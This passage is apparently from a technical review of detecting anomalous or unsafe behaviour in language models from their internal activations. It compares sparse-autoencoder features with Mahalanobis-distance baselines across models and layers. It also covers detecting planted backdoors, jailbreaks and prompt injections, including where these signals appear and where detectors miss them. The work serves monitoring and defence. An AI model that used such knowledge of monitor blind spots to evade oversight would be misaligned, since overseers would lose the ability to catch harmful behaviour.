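The Mahalanobis baseline might also have done better with weaker regularisation than Chen and colleagues tried. They tested five strengths, and the weakest was best on all six models.

### Typos and the energy score

In an appendix, Suresh and colleagues tested how well three scores separate clean stories from misspelt ones on their small GPT-2 model: the energy score, the Mahalanobis distance, and entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty. The energy score beat the Mahalanobis distance.

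| Score | AUROC, typos in 20% of words | AUROC, typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The 0.05 advantage at 20% typos is larger than any average advantage that SAE features showed over a strong score in the other two studies. But the conditions suited the SAE unusually well, because it was trained on exactly the kind of data defined as normal. On Llama 3.1 8B, the energy scores of clean and misspelt stories overlapped more, and Suresh and colleagues report no comparison with the Mahalanobis distance for that model.

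Suresh and colleagues also correlated the scores text by text, which the Llama comparison of feature sets did not do. At 20% typos, the energy score had a correlation of −0.07 with the Mahalanobis distance and 0.09 with entropy. They present these low correlations as evidence that their score captures something distinct. The energy score and the Mahalanobis distance both detected typos better than chance, so they probably respond to different signs of typos. A low correlation alone would not show this, since random numbers would have one too.

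The correlation between those two scores rose to 0.66 at 80% typos, but they may still measure different things. Two scores that both separate clean from misspelt texts will correlate over the whole collection even if they are unrelated within each group. In that case, with normally distributed scores and groups of equal size, the AUROCs in the table would produce correlations of about 0.24 at 20% typos and 0.75 at 80%. The reported correlations are lower at both levels, assuming they cover both groups, as the appendix suggests. The two scores therefore seem to rank texts differently within a group, and a detector that used both might perform better than either one, though Suresh and colleagues didn't test this.

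Their main argument for the energy score comes from fine-tuning instead. They sorted misspelt stories by score, divided them into ten equal groups, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the small model on each group. They then measured each copy's loss on other misspelt stories. When the stories were sorted by energy score, training on the highest-scoring group gave a loss 2.9% lower than training on the lowest. The difference was 1.6% for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.1% for entropy.

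This experiment doesn't test detection directly. Every story in it contains typos, so the score only has to rank anomalies against one another, not tell an anomaly from a normal input. A score could pick out the misspelt stories that are most useful for training and still give high values to many clean ones. High-scoring stories might also be better training material for a reason unrelated to typos, such as a richer vocabulary.

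The percentages also don't show which score picks the best training stories. Each loss is given as a percentage of the loss from the lowest group, apparently the lowest group under the same score, so a large improvement could mean that the energy score's highest group was especially useful or its lowest group was especially useless. Suresh and colleagues say the energy score gave a lower final loss in every group, but the relative figures alone can't confirm that.

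### Evidence from supervised classifiers

Classifiers trained on labelled examples show a similar pattern. Chen and colleagues trained linear probes and small neural networks to separate safe from unsafe responses. At a 5% false alarm rate, averaged over all six models, the neural network caught 93% of unsafe inputs with SAE features and 92% with raw activations. The linear probe's results depended much more on its input and training. It caught 82% with raw activations, 93% with SAE features and a constant offset, and 77% with SAE features and no offset. An offset can't change how a trained probe ranks inputs, so the gap between 93% and 77% must come from differences in training.

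SAE features also show no consistent advantage in other work on probing. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that SAE probes rarely beat probes on activations, except in conditions such as scarce data, noisy labels or a shift in the inputs. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE features from Gemma 2 can be used to detect unanswerable questions. Within one data set, the best single features reached an accuracy of about 0.8, compared with 0.9 for a linear probe on activations. The accuracy of both varied widely on other data sets. On some of these, features other than the ones selected on the original data performed well.

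This difficulty also applies to anomaly detection, where the builder has no anomalous examples to guide the choice of features. The advantage with scarce labels may not carry over, because a supervised probe can still use its few labels to find the relevant features.

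## How detection differs between model families

A detector that works on one language model can fail on another of about the same size. EleutherAI developed its detectors on Mistral 7B and held out Llama 3.1 8B for testing. When the team fine-tuned Llama on the same quirky data sets in the same way, detection stayed strong on arithmetic but fell to roughly chance on the other tasks.

### Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B by data set

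For each data set, Johnston and colleagues report the average and best AUROC over their online detectors, each of which combines its scores from all layers. The averages cover different detectors for the two models, so the last two columns of the table show a detector used on both models, the Mahalanobis distance on activations, averaged over single layers.

| Data set | Mistral, average (best) | Llama, average (best) | Mistral, Mahalanobis | Llama, Mahalanobis |
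|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 (1.000) | 0.932 (1.000) | 0.891 | 0.925 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 (1.000) | 0.898 (1.000) | 0.899 | 0.907 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 (1.000) | 0.921 (1.000) | 0.857 | 0.936 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 (0.999) | 0.890 (1.000) | 0.875 | 0.867 |
| Squaring | 0.962 (0.976) | 0.971 (1.000) | – | 0.930 |
| Population | 0.909 (0.987) | 0.494 (0.581) | 0.867 | 0.504 |
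| Hemisphere | 0.804 (0.952) | 0.524 (0.583) | 0.812 | 0.513 |
| NLI | 0.736 (0.957) | 0.529 (0.558) | 0.549 | 0.525 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 (0.760) | 0.528 (0.741) | 0.597 | 0.532 |
| SciQ | 0.524 (0.642) | 0.415 (0.572) | 0.464 | 0.419 |

The best detector is nearly perfect on arithmetic for both models. Mistral's averages are lower because they include two weak methods that the researchers ran only on that model. One uses a probe trained to tell common misconceptions from true statements, and it scored 0.408 on Addition. The other measures how much the model's answer shifts when the prompt is reworded, and it scored 0.544. The five other detectors with a published combined score all reached at least 0.98 on Addition.

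Outside arithmetic, Llama's average never exceeds 0.529. Mistral's averages are higher, but with the Mahalanobis distance its advantage is large only on Population and Hemisphere. The Mahalanobis distance does poorly on both models on NLI, Sentiment and SciQ. Mistral's best result on NLI, 0.957, comes from the local outlier factor on attribution features, which reached only 0.553 on Llama.

The SAE results cover only Llama, so the two models can be compared only on activations, attribution features and probe shift. On Llama, SAE features followed the same pattern as these three. The L0 distance, combined over layers, had an AUROC of 1.000 on Addition and 0.481 on Population.

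Detectors still performed worse on Llama than on Mistral when they had access to the unlabelled test inputs. Quantum entropy, the best offline score, reached 1.000 on Mistral for both Population and Hemisphere when it combined all layers, but only 0.538 and 0.622 on Llama. It helped more on Sentiment, scoring 0.975 on Mistral and 0.789 on Llama.

### Weaker quirks and lower confidence

The simplest explanation is that Llama never learned to answer differently for Bob. This accounts for the results on Hemisphere, NLI and SciQ, where EleutherAI found that Llama preferred the wrong character's answers on average under at least one name.

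Llama did learn Bob's rule on Population and Sentiment, but detection also failed there. Sentiment is weak evidence about the difference between the models, because online detectors also struggled with it on Mistral. Population shows the difference most clearly, because both models learned the rule but detection failed only on Llama. The reversal of correct answers between Population's easy and hard questions can't explain this by itself, because it was present for both models.

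EleutherAI found the results discouraging because they suggest that a model can develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that these detectors do not reliably catch. The concern is reasonable, but the five failed data sets are weaker evidence of a difference between the two models than they appear. Three had no reliable quirk to detect, and detection was difficult in both models on a fourth.

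Llama's quirks may also have been too weak to detect even where it learned them. On the non-arithmetic data sets, it gave its answers less extreme probabilities than Mistral did. It also favoured the truth, giving Alice's answers more weight under Bob's name than it gave Bob's answers under Alice's. Mistral was more often confidently wrong. EleutherAI thought longer training would probably not have strengthened Llama's quirks without harming its performance elsewhere.

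Across Llama's data sets, detection was better where quirks were stronger, but this relationship was weaker on Mistral. If low confidence caused the failures, the difference between Alice's and Bob's activations should also be smaller.

### Class separation

EleutherAI measured that difference with the class separation. At a given layer, let $\mu_{\text{Alice}}$ and $\mu_{\text{Bob}}$ be the mean activations on the two characters' test questions, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of all the test activations together:

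$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

The trace $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance, and its square root is the overall spread, or the typical distance of an activation from the common mean. Because the formula uses squared distances, the two centres are a tenth of the overall spread apart at a separation of 0.01 and about a third of it apart at 0.1. If the two groups are the same size, the gap between their centres accounts for $S/4$ of the total variance, which is only 0.25% at a separation of 0.01.

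Johnston and colleagues found that no detector had a high AUROC when the separation was below 0.01, and few had a low AUROC when it was above 0.1. The notable exception was SciQ, where AUROC was low despite a separation above 0.1, perhaps because its labels were reversed.

The earlier example of Gaussian activations in 4,096 dimensions gives similar thresholds. If each dimension has a variance of 1, the squared Mahalanobis distance of normal inputs has a standard deviation of about 90. A separation of 0.01 raises an anomaly's average squared distance by about 41, which gives an AUROC of about 0.62. A separation of 0.1 raises it by about 410, which gives an AUROC above 0.99.

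The relationship between separation and AUROC is weaker for real activations, whose total variance comes mostly from a few directions. A shift along a low-variance direction can be easy to detect and still give a low separation. This may be why EleutherAI found three cases with a fairly high AUROC despite a fairly low separation, at particular layers of Mistral on Population, Subtraction and Addition.

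Llama had lower separation than Mistral, and separation predicted the performance of the Mahalanobis distance very well. So detection failed on Llama because Bob's rule shifted its activations too little for a distance-based detector to pick up. These results don't explain why the shift was so small.

Low confidence was a poor explanation. EleutherAI computed the same separation on the model's output scores and compared it with the separation in the activations. The output separation accounted for only 9% of the variation in the activation separation when the team treated each layer as a separate case, and 18% when it averaged over layers. How strongly a model's answers change with the name is therefore only weakly related to how far its activations move.

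Class separation can show why a detector failed, but it can't predict whether a detector will catch an unknown anomaly. Calculating it requires the centre of the anomalous activations, which can only be found from examples already labelled as anomalous. An operator with enough of those examples could train a classifier instead. EleutherAI also tried using the total variance of the model's output scores, which requires no anomalous labels, but it accounted for 21% of the variation in separation, too little to rely on.

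### Safety detection on six models

Chen and colleagues tested more models, using harmful responses instead of Bob's answers as the anomalies. Each table cell gives the AUROC followed by the TPR at 5% FPR.

| Model | FreqMask-KM | LearnedMask-LoRA | Mahalanobis distance | Gaussian mixture | One-class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762, 29% | 0.794, 36% | 0.756, 26% | 0.780, 34% | 0.756, 22% |
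| Ministral 8B | 0.914, 68% | 0.896, 69% | 0.892, 46% | 0.881, 66% | 0.829, 69% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 0.937, 46% | 0.912, 45% | 0.913, 41% | 0.906, 38% | 0.841, 19% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915, 43% | 0.917, 58% | 0.914, 46% | 0.942, 64% | 0.885, 25% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.900, 54% | 0.919, 72% | 0.843, 42% | 0.925, 73% | 0.850, 57% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856, 26% | 0.904, 64% | 0.901, 64% | 0.861, 62% | 0.886, 51% |

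No detector is best on every model. By AUROC, FreqMask-KM is best on Ministral and LLaMA3, the Gaussian mixture on Qwen3 and GPT-oss, and LearnedMask-LoRA on Qwen2 and Gemma 4. The one-class support vector machine (SVM) catches the largest share of unsafe inputs on Ministral but the smallest share among these five detectors on LLaMA3, a model of the same size.

LearnedMask-LoRA is the most consistent method, with an AUROC within 0.025 of the best on every model. This is partly because the researchers made some decisions separately for each model. The low-rank adapters raised the AUROC by 0.096 on LLaMA3 but would have lowered it from 0.919 to 0.818 on GPT-oss, so the researchers left them out there. They needed unsafe examples to make that decision.

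On Qwen2 1.5B, the smallest model, every detector scores below 0.80. Chen and colleagues conclude that the quality of a model's representations limits detection without unsafe examples. However, a linear probe trained on labelled examples reached 0.982 on Qwen2, higher than its 0.972 on LLaMA3. Qwen2's activations therefore do contain the difference between safe and unsafe responses, but that difference doesn't place unsafe responses far from safe ones.

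Among the five larger models, size does not predict performance. The best AUROC is between 0.914 and 0.942 on the three 8-billion-parameter models, 0.925 on GPT-oss and 0.904 on Gemma 4.

Several other differences between the models make any trend hard to read:

- Each model has its own SAE, and the researchers trained these with different sparsity penalties and for different lengths of time. GPT-oss needed a far larger penalty because its activations are about 34 times the size of the smallest in the study.
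- The detectors read layer 20 on three models, layer 25 on two and layer 30 on one. The best depth varies by family: according to *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), the signal of a planted backdoor is in the middle layers of Llama 3 but the late layers of Gemma 2.
- The anomalies differ too. The attack methods tailor some of their text to the model under attack, and each detector reads the end of that model's own response.
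- The researchers chose each detector's settings separately for each model by AUROC, using the unsafe examples.

### Larger and better-trained models

Llama 3.1 8B is only slightly larger than Mistral 7B but more capable. Johnston and colleagues ask whether training on more text generally makes anomalies harder to detect, or whether the drop in detection is specific to these two models. They note that a general trend would reverse an earlier result.

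*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared detection across models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. It used ordinary requests for help as the reference set and harmful requests as the anomalies, and scored each request by its squared Mahalanobis distance minus its squared diagonal distance. Detection improved with model size, and the middle layers of the largest model gave the best AUROC, about 0.85.

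A few labelled examples mattered more than model size. With ten labelled harmful prompts, the detector scored 0.94 on the largest model and 0.86 on the smallest. Without them, it scored slightly below 0.86 even on a model 4,000 times the size of the smallest.

The two studies do not directly contradict each other, since Bai and colleagues varied model size, while Mistral and Llama differ mainly in their training. The anomalies also differ. A harmful request is an unusual input, and a larger model may represent its subject more distinctly. Bob's questions are ordinary, and only the way the model answers them is unusual. The choice of score may also matter, since Johnston and colleagues found in preliminary tests on quirky models that the 2022 score did much worse than the plain Mahalanobis distance.

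Other evidence is mixed. Mallen and colleagues found no significant difference in AUROC between the models in the original quirky experiments. But the detectors only had to tell two names apart and were close to perfect on most data sets, so there was little room for models to differ. In Shaheen and Mendelson's tests of topic restriction, the larger Gemma 2 model did better on the most varied set of requests.

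Feng and colleagues varied the size of the guard model, which reads conversations that other models produced. Their results therefore concern how large a monitor should be, not whether large models are easier to monitor. The table gives the average share of alignment failures caught at a 1% false alarm rate.

| Guard model built on | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis distance | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
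| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29.3% | 34.1% | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0% | 38.4% | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.0% | 43.6% | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.5% | 32.9% | 3.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 44.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 40.4% | 43.0% | 2.6 |

With Qwen2.5, both the share caught and the gain from adding the Mahalanobis distance rise with model size. With Gemma 2, both rise from 2 to 9 billion parameters and then fall. Feng and colleagues suspect that the largest Gemma model trained poorly because they used the same training settings for every size. When they added both the Mahalanobis distance and perplexity to the smallest Qwen guard, it caught 36.7%, slightly more than the 36.0% caught by the 32-billion-parameter guard alone.

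Detectors probably recognise unusual requests better in larger models, at least within one family. It is unclear whether better training hides unusual processing, because the evidence comes from only one pair of models and mainly one data set. A fair test would give the same quirk to models of several sizes and training stages from a single family, confirm that each had learned it, and run the same detector on all of them. The largest model in these studies has 52 billion parameters, so the results offer little guidance on much larger models.

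### Revalidating a detector on a new model

These results suggest the following steps for anyone who moves a detector to a new model, including a fine-tuned version of the old one:

1. Run the reference inputs through the new model and refit the detector on its activations. If the detector reads responses, generate those again too.
2. Obtain some known anomalies, for example by fine-tuning a copy of the model to follow a faulty rule, and confirm that the copy really behaves anomalously.
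3. Measure the class separation of those anomalies at each available layer. If it is below about 0.01 everywhere, a different distance is unlikely to help much, and other measurements such as attribution features are a better bet. If it is above 0.1 and the AUROC is still poor, suspect the reference set, as with SciQ.
4. Choose the layer, SAE and detector settings again. On Ministral, changing FreqMask-KM from 50 clusters to 100 cut its AUROC from 0.914 to 0.768, while on LLaMA3 the same change made almost no difference. Keep some anomalies of a different kind out of this step, so that the final test doesn't reuse the examples that guided the choices.
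5. Compare the result with the Mahalanobis distance and a Gaussian mixture on raw activations, using both AUROC and the share of anomalies caught at the intended false alarm rate.
6. Test harmless inputs from sources outside the reference set. At a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, Chen and colleagues found that FreqMask-KM flagged 12% of such inputs on GPT-oss and 92% on Qwen2 1.5B.
7. Set a new alarm threshold from the new model's scores on held-out normal inputs. For FreqMask-KM, the threshold that gave 5% false alarms was 18.9 on Gemma 4 and 2,094 on GPT-oss.

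## Working with features for only some layers

Anyone who can run an open model can compute a Mahalanobis distance on its raw activations at any layer, but SAE features exist only where someone has trained an SAE. Each SAE works for only one site in one layer of one model, so an SAE trained on MLP outputs doesn't work on the residual stream. Missing layers limit what a detector can catch and make its results harder to compare with those of detectors that use raw activations.

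### Which layers have published SAEs

Training general-purpose SAEs for a whole model takes a lot of compute and storage. For *Gemma Scope* (2024), Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained more than 400 SAEs on the Gemma 2 models, which took over 20% of GPT-3's training compute and about 20 pebibytes (more than 20 million gigabytes) of stored activations.

SAEs also take up memory when a detector runs. An SAE with 65,536 features for Llama 3.1 8B has about 537 million weights. SAEs of this size for all 32 layers would have about 17 billion weights, twice as many as the model.

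For these reasons, some developers release SAEs for only one layer or a few. The table lists the main releases for open models.

| Release | Model | Layers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | All |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 9, 20 and 31 of 42 |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 27B | 10, 22 and 34 of 46 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, five sizes from 270M to 27B, base and instruction-tuned | All |
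| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | All |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B | 19 of 32 |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.3 70B | 50 of 80 |
| Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas | Gemma 4 E2B, instruction-tuned | All |

For the partly covered Gemma 2 models, the *gemma scope* model card lists layers at roughly a fifth, a half and three quarters of the model's depth. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the successor in December, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer and sublayer. The single-layer SAEs come from Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (2025), and Suresh and colleagues used the one for layer 19. Llama Scope has SAEs for several sites in each layer, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses those for the MLP outputs.

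Even when every layer has an SAE, some SAEs may be less useful than others. The *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas* covers every residual-stream layer, but its SAE for layer 8 activates an average of 1,151 features per token, over ten times as many as a typical SAE in Chen and colleagues' study. When so many features are active on normal inputs, fewer are rare enough to be useful in a score based on rare features.

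### How two layers affected the Llama results

EleutherAI had SAEs for only layers 23 and 29 of Llama 3.1 8B, both in the last third of the model. Its detectors on raw activations also used earlier layers, some of which gave weaker results. Averaging the results of single layers therefore favours the SAE features, because their average includes only late layers.

EleutherAI ran the normalising flows on the same two layers, where they closely matched raw activations, so their results can stand in for a same-layer comparison. The table gives AUROCs averaged over single layers, with the AUROC after combining layers in brackets.

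| Data set | Activations, more layers | Flow outputs, layers 23 and 29 | SAE, diagonal distance | SAE, L0 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.925 (1.000) | 0.994 (0.999) | 0.999 (1.000) | 0.998 (1.000) |
| Multiplication | 0.936 (1.000) | 1.000 (1.000) | 1.000 (1.000) | 0.999 (1.000) |
| Modular addition | 0.867 (0.964) | 0.954 (0.965) | 0.980 (0.983) | 0.956 (0.986) |
| Hemisphere | 0.513 (0.517) | 0.491 (0.491) | 0.498 (0.508) | 0.498 (0.501) |

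On Addition, the SAE features appear to outperform raw activations by 0.074, but they outperform the flow outputs by only 0.005. On Modular addition, the diagonal distance still outperforms the flow by 0.026, and by about 0.02 when the layers are combined. The choice of layers therefore explains most of the apparent advantage, though a small advantage may remain on one data set.

The combined scores are fairer, but a tie at 1.000 doesn't show that two detectors are equally good, since neither could have scored higher. Harder data sets would separate them better. The published averages also need care, because the single-layer mean that Johnston and colleagues report for the local outlier factor on Llama is identical to the combined score on all four of these data sets. That mean probably contains only the combined score.

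A fair test of the features uses the same layers, token positions, reference inputs and method of combining layers for both the feature detector and the raw-activation detector. It also reports each layer separately, so readers can see whether one bad layer lowers an average. An operator choosing a detector needs to know which one works best with everything available. In that comparison, the raw-activation detector should use every layer, because being available at every layer is a real advantage of raw activations.

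### Base-model SAEs on fine-tuned models

EleutherAI applied base-model SAEs to fine-tuned models. Suppose fine-tuning moves an activation from $x$ to $x + \Delta$. Before the SAE decides which features to activate, the input to feature $j$ changes by

$$w_j^\top \Delta$$

where $w_j$ is that feature's row of the encoder matrix. If the change is small for every feature, the same features stay active at nearly the same strengths, and most of the shift ends up in the reconstruction error. If it is large for some features, they switch on or off, even though none of them learned to represent the new behaviour. A base-model SAE can therefore register a new behaviour without having a feature for it.

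Base-model features gave near-perfect detection on Addition and Multiplication in the fine-tuned models. On Hemisphere, SAE features and raw activations both performed at about chance, so the SAE doesn't explain that failure. However, these data sets are a weak test of transfer because the Llama results are mostly either near-perfect or near chance. An SAE that lost a moderate amount of information could still do well on the easy tasks, and on the hard ones detection was already too poor for the loss to show.

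The flow performed poorly under the base model's own distribution, which showed that the statistics defining normal activity transferred much worse than the features did. The energy score's feature frequencies and median reconstruction error should therefore come from the fine-tuned model too.

Before relying on a base-model SAE for a fine-tuned model, builders can run the same normal prompts through both models and compare the SAE's reconstruction error as a share of each model's activation variance. A large increase in the fine-tuned model means that the SAE is missing much of what fine-tuning changed. The Gemma Scope 2 developers fine-tuned their base-model SAEs for the instruction-tuned models instead of relying on transfer alone, but a company's own fine-tuned model will rarely have a matching set of SAEs.

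### Whether one layer is enough

Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a change that appears early can persist to the end, and features for one late layer could be enough to detect it. But later layers may cancel the change or add so much normal variation that it no longer stands out.

Suresh and colleagues found that detection hardly depended on the layer in their small GPT-2 model, which has eight layers. They used the energy score at each layer to classify stories as clean or misspelt, with typos in 80% of the words of the misspelt ones. They then measured the agreement between every pair of layers with Cohen's kappa:

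$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of stories on which two layers agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It ranged from 0.866, between the first and last layers, to 0.984, between neighbouring layers in the middle.

This agreement is weak evidence about harder cases because the task was so easy. At layer 6, the best threshold classified 98.8% of stories correctly. Two layers with that accuracy would have a kappa of about 0.95 even if their mistakes were unrelated, assuming equal numbers of clean and misspelt stories. High agreement therefore doesn't show that the layers detect the same signs of typos, or that they would agree on stories with only a few typos. On Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers used only layer 19. They recommend using held-out data to choose the layer, and suggest starting with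 the middle-to-late layers.

The choice of layer mattered much more in safety detection. Chen and colleagues trained a new SAE at each of several layers and ran FreqMask-KM with its other settings unchanged. The AUROCs in this table cover only HarmBench attacks, so they aren't comparable with the averages over three categories in the main results.

| Model | Layer in main results | Best layer tested | Range over other layers |
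|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 8B | 25 (0.956) | 25 (0.956) | 0.785–0.924 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 20 (0.966) | 20 (0.966) | 0.842–0.932 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 25 (0.828) | 12 (0.963) | 0.807–0.963 |

On LLaMA3, the AUROC was 0.799 at layer 24 and 0.956 at layer 25. Neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, so the safety information is unlikely to have appeared all at once at layer 25. The detector's settings are a more likely cause of the difference, since the researchers had chosen the number of clusters and the mask size for layer 25. Differences between separately trained SAEs may also have contributed. The results show that a detector tuned at one layer can perform much worse at an adjacent one, so they aren't reliable evidence of which layers contain safety information.

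### Where different anomalies appear

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* shows the effect of depth more clearly, because it applies one simple score to every layer and has no SAEs to retrain. Min, Pham and Sun looked for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted through fine-tuning that appear when the input contains a trigger. They tested 14 backdoors on each of four models and divided each model's layers into thirds. The table gives the average AUROC within each third and, in brackets, the number of backdoors whose best single layer was in that third.

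| Model | Early third | Middle third | Late third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.675 (3) | 0.807 (7) | 0.821 (4) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.605 (0) | 0.794 (5) | 0.892 (9) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.518 (0) | 0.827 (3) | 0.955 (11) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.580 (0) | 0.722 (4) | 0.872 (10) |

On Gemma 2, late layers are a good default. On Llama 3, middle and late layers perform similarly on average, but the best layer was in the middle third for half the backdoors. If this pattern holds for Llama 3.1 8B, SAEs for only layers 23 and 29 would miss the best layer for most backdoors. They might still detect many of those backdoors, but less reliably.

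The depth also depended on the type of attack. Jailbreak prompts caused the largest anomalies in the first few layers, while prompt injections, which hide new instructions in a document the model is processing, caused the largest anomalies in the middle layers. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and the attacks differ in other ways too. For example, the backdoors were in fine-tuned models, while the other two attacks targeted models without extra training. Still, a layer chosen using only one type of anomaly may work poorly for the others.

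### Combining scores from several layers

The same study combines all layers instead of choosing one. Let $h_\ell$ be the activation at layer $\ell$ for the last token of the prompt. The detector takes the difference between activations at neighbouring layers, $\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$, and computes its diagonal Mahalanobis distance, $s_\ell$, from the differences on normal inputs.

Some layers have much larger scores than others, so the detector converts each $s_\ell$ to a z-score $z_\ell$ by subtracting that layer's mean score on normal inputs and dividing by its standard deviation. It then computes a Mahalanobis distance $D$ over the layer scores, using a covariance matrix estimated with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. The matrix covers only a few dozen layers instead of thousands of dimensions, so 200 normal examples are enough for a usable estimate.

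Suppose two neighbouring layers have scores with a correlation of 0.9. An input with a z-score of 3 at both layers gets a distance of 3.1, while one with 3 at one layer and 0 at the other gets 6.9. The larger distance helps detect anomalies that affect only one layer. But $D$ treats positive and negative deviations alike, so an input with −3 at both layers also gets 3.1, even though it is closer to the normal average than most normal inputs are. To flag only high scores, a builder could set negative z-scores to zero before combining them.

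The combined detector missed an average of 0.7% of the inputs containing a trigger on Gemma 2, 0.9% on Qwen2.5 7B, 9.4% on Llama 3 and 6.8% on the larger Qwen model. The averages for Llama 3 and the larger Qwen model fall to 4.2% and 1.3% without one fine-tuned copy of each that misbehaved even when the trigger was absent. The detector achieved these miss rates with average false alarm rates between 12.5% and 15.7%, much higher than the 5% used in the safety tests.

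Combining all layers can also dilute a strong signal from one of them. For one backdoor on the larger Qwen model, a single late layer reached an AUROC of 0.989, yet the combined detector missed 10% of the triggered inputs. Min, Pham and Sun attribute the misses to the other layers weakening a signal that peaks in the late layers. A detector could use the highest layer score alongside the combined one, but it would need a new threshold because the maximum of many scores is often high on normal inputs too.

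### Transitions between adjacent layers

With SAEs at every layer, a detector can also learn which features usually follow which. Shaheen and Mendelson did this with SAEs of about 16,000 features. Their detector drops features that are very common in general text, then keeps the ten strongest remaining features at each layer and ignores how strong each one is.

Let $T_\ell$ be the set of ten features at layer $\ell$. For each pair of adjacent layers, the detector counts $m_i$, the number of reference inputs with feature $i$ in $T_{\ell-1}$, and $m_{ij}$, the number that also have feature $j$ in $T_\ell$. It estimates the probability of moving from $i$ to $j$ as

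$$P_{i \to j} = \frac{m_{ij} + \alpha}{10\,m_i + \alpha d}$$

where $d$ is the number of features in the dictionary. The factor of 10 is there because each input has ten features at the next layer. The constant $\alpha$ keeps unseen transitions from having a probability of zero. The anomaly score is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, over all 100 pairs of features at each of the $L-1$ steps between layers:

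$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{100\,(L-1)}\sum_{\ell=2}^{L}\;\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,T_{\ell-1}\times T_\ell} \ln P_{i \to j}$$

This is a first-order Markov model because each probability depends only on the previous layer.

For example, with a dictionary of 16,384 features and $\alpha = 1$, suppose feature $i$ is among the top ten on 500 reference inputs. If feature $j$ follows on 400 of these inputs, the transition has a probability of 401/(5,000 + 16,384) and adds 4.0 to the sum. A transition from feature $i$ that never occurred adds 10.0.

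If feature $i$ never appeared in the reference set, every transition from it adds 9.7. An unseen transition from a familiar feature therefore scores higher than a transition from a new feature. The score is better suited to finding unusual sequences of familiar features than to counting new features, which the L0 distance already does.

### Evidence that transitions help

Before fitting the Markov model, Shaheen and Mendelson tried a simpler method. They listed every feature seen at each layer across the reference set, then counted how many of a new input's top features were on the list, which is essentially the L0 distance in reverse. They did the same for pairs of features in adjacent layers and for sequences of features across three layers.

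| What the list contains | AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% of anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Single features | 0.845 | 44.5% |
| Pairs from adjacent layers | 0.916 | 39.0% |
| Sequences across three layers | 0.913 | 40.5% |

Pairs clearly did better than single features, but the experiment doesn't show that the pairs have to come from different layers. Two features in the same layer can also form a new pair when each is already familiar. Testing a list of pairs within each layer would show how much of the gain comes from pairing features across layers. If that list did as well, a detector could get most of the benefit from a single SAE.

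The Markov model reached an average AUROC of 0.919 on the four AGNews tests. Two sequence models that were more complex, one of them a recurrent neural network, scored 0.910 and 0.912, so using information from more than one layer back did not improve detection.

The researchers also tried transitions without an SAE by keeping only the positions of the 32 largest numbers in each raw activation. With the same sequence model, the AUROC was 0.753, compared with 0.912 for SAE features. SAE features therefore suit this kind of score much better. But this method discards most of a raw activation, and the paper has no comparison with the Mahalanobis distance.

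Its main baseline is a likelihood ratio, which requires a copy of the model fine-tuned on the permitted topic. This detector flags an input unless the fine-tuned model gives it a sufficiently higher probability than the original model does. The table gives AUROCs, with AGNews averaged over its four tests.

| Anomalies | Markov, 2B | Likelihood ratio, 2B | Markov, 9B | Likelihood ratio, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
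| IMDB film reviews, far | 0.917 | 0.998 | 0.954 | 0.995 |
| SST-2 film reviews, far | 0.978 | 0.999 | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| AGNews, near | 0.920 | 0.765 | 0.853 | 0.753 |
| ROSTD, near | 0.953 | 0.973 | 0.945 | 0.955 |
| SNIPS, near | 0.970 | 0.975 | 0.900 | 0.980 |
| CLINC150, near | 0.739 | 0.866 | 0.836 | 0.849 |

The likelihood ratio does better than the Markov score on every data set except AGNews, where the Markov score is far ahead. Fine-tuning on one news subject probably makes news writing in general more likely, which would raise the ratio for the other subjects too. When the anomalies differ in style, as film reviews differ from newsgroup posts, the same effect helps the likelihood ratio. To catch 95% of the IMDB reviews on the smaller model, the Markov detector would flag 62% of normal posts, compared with 0.7% for the likelihood ratio.

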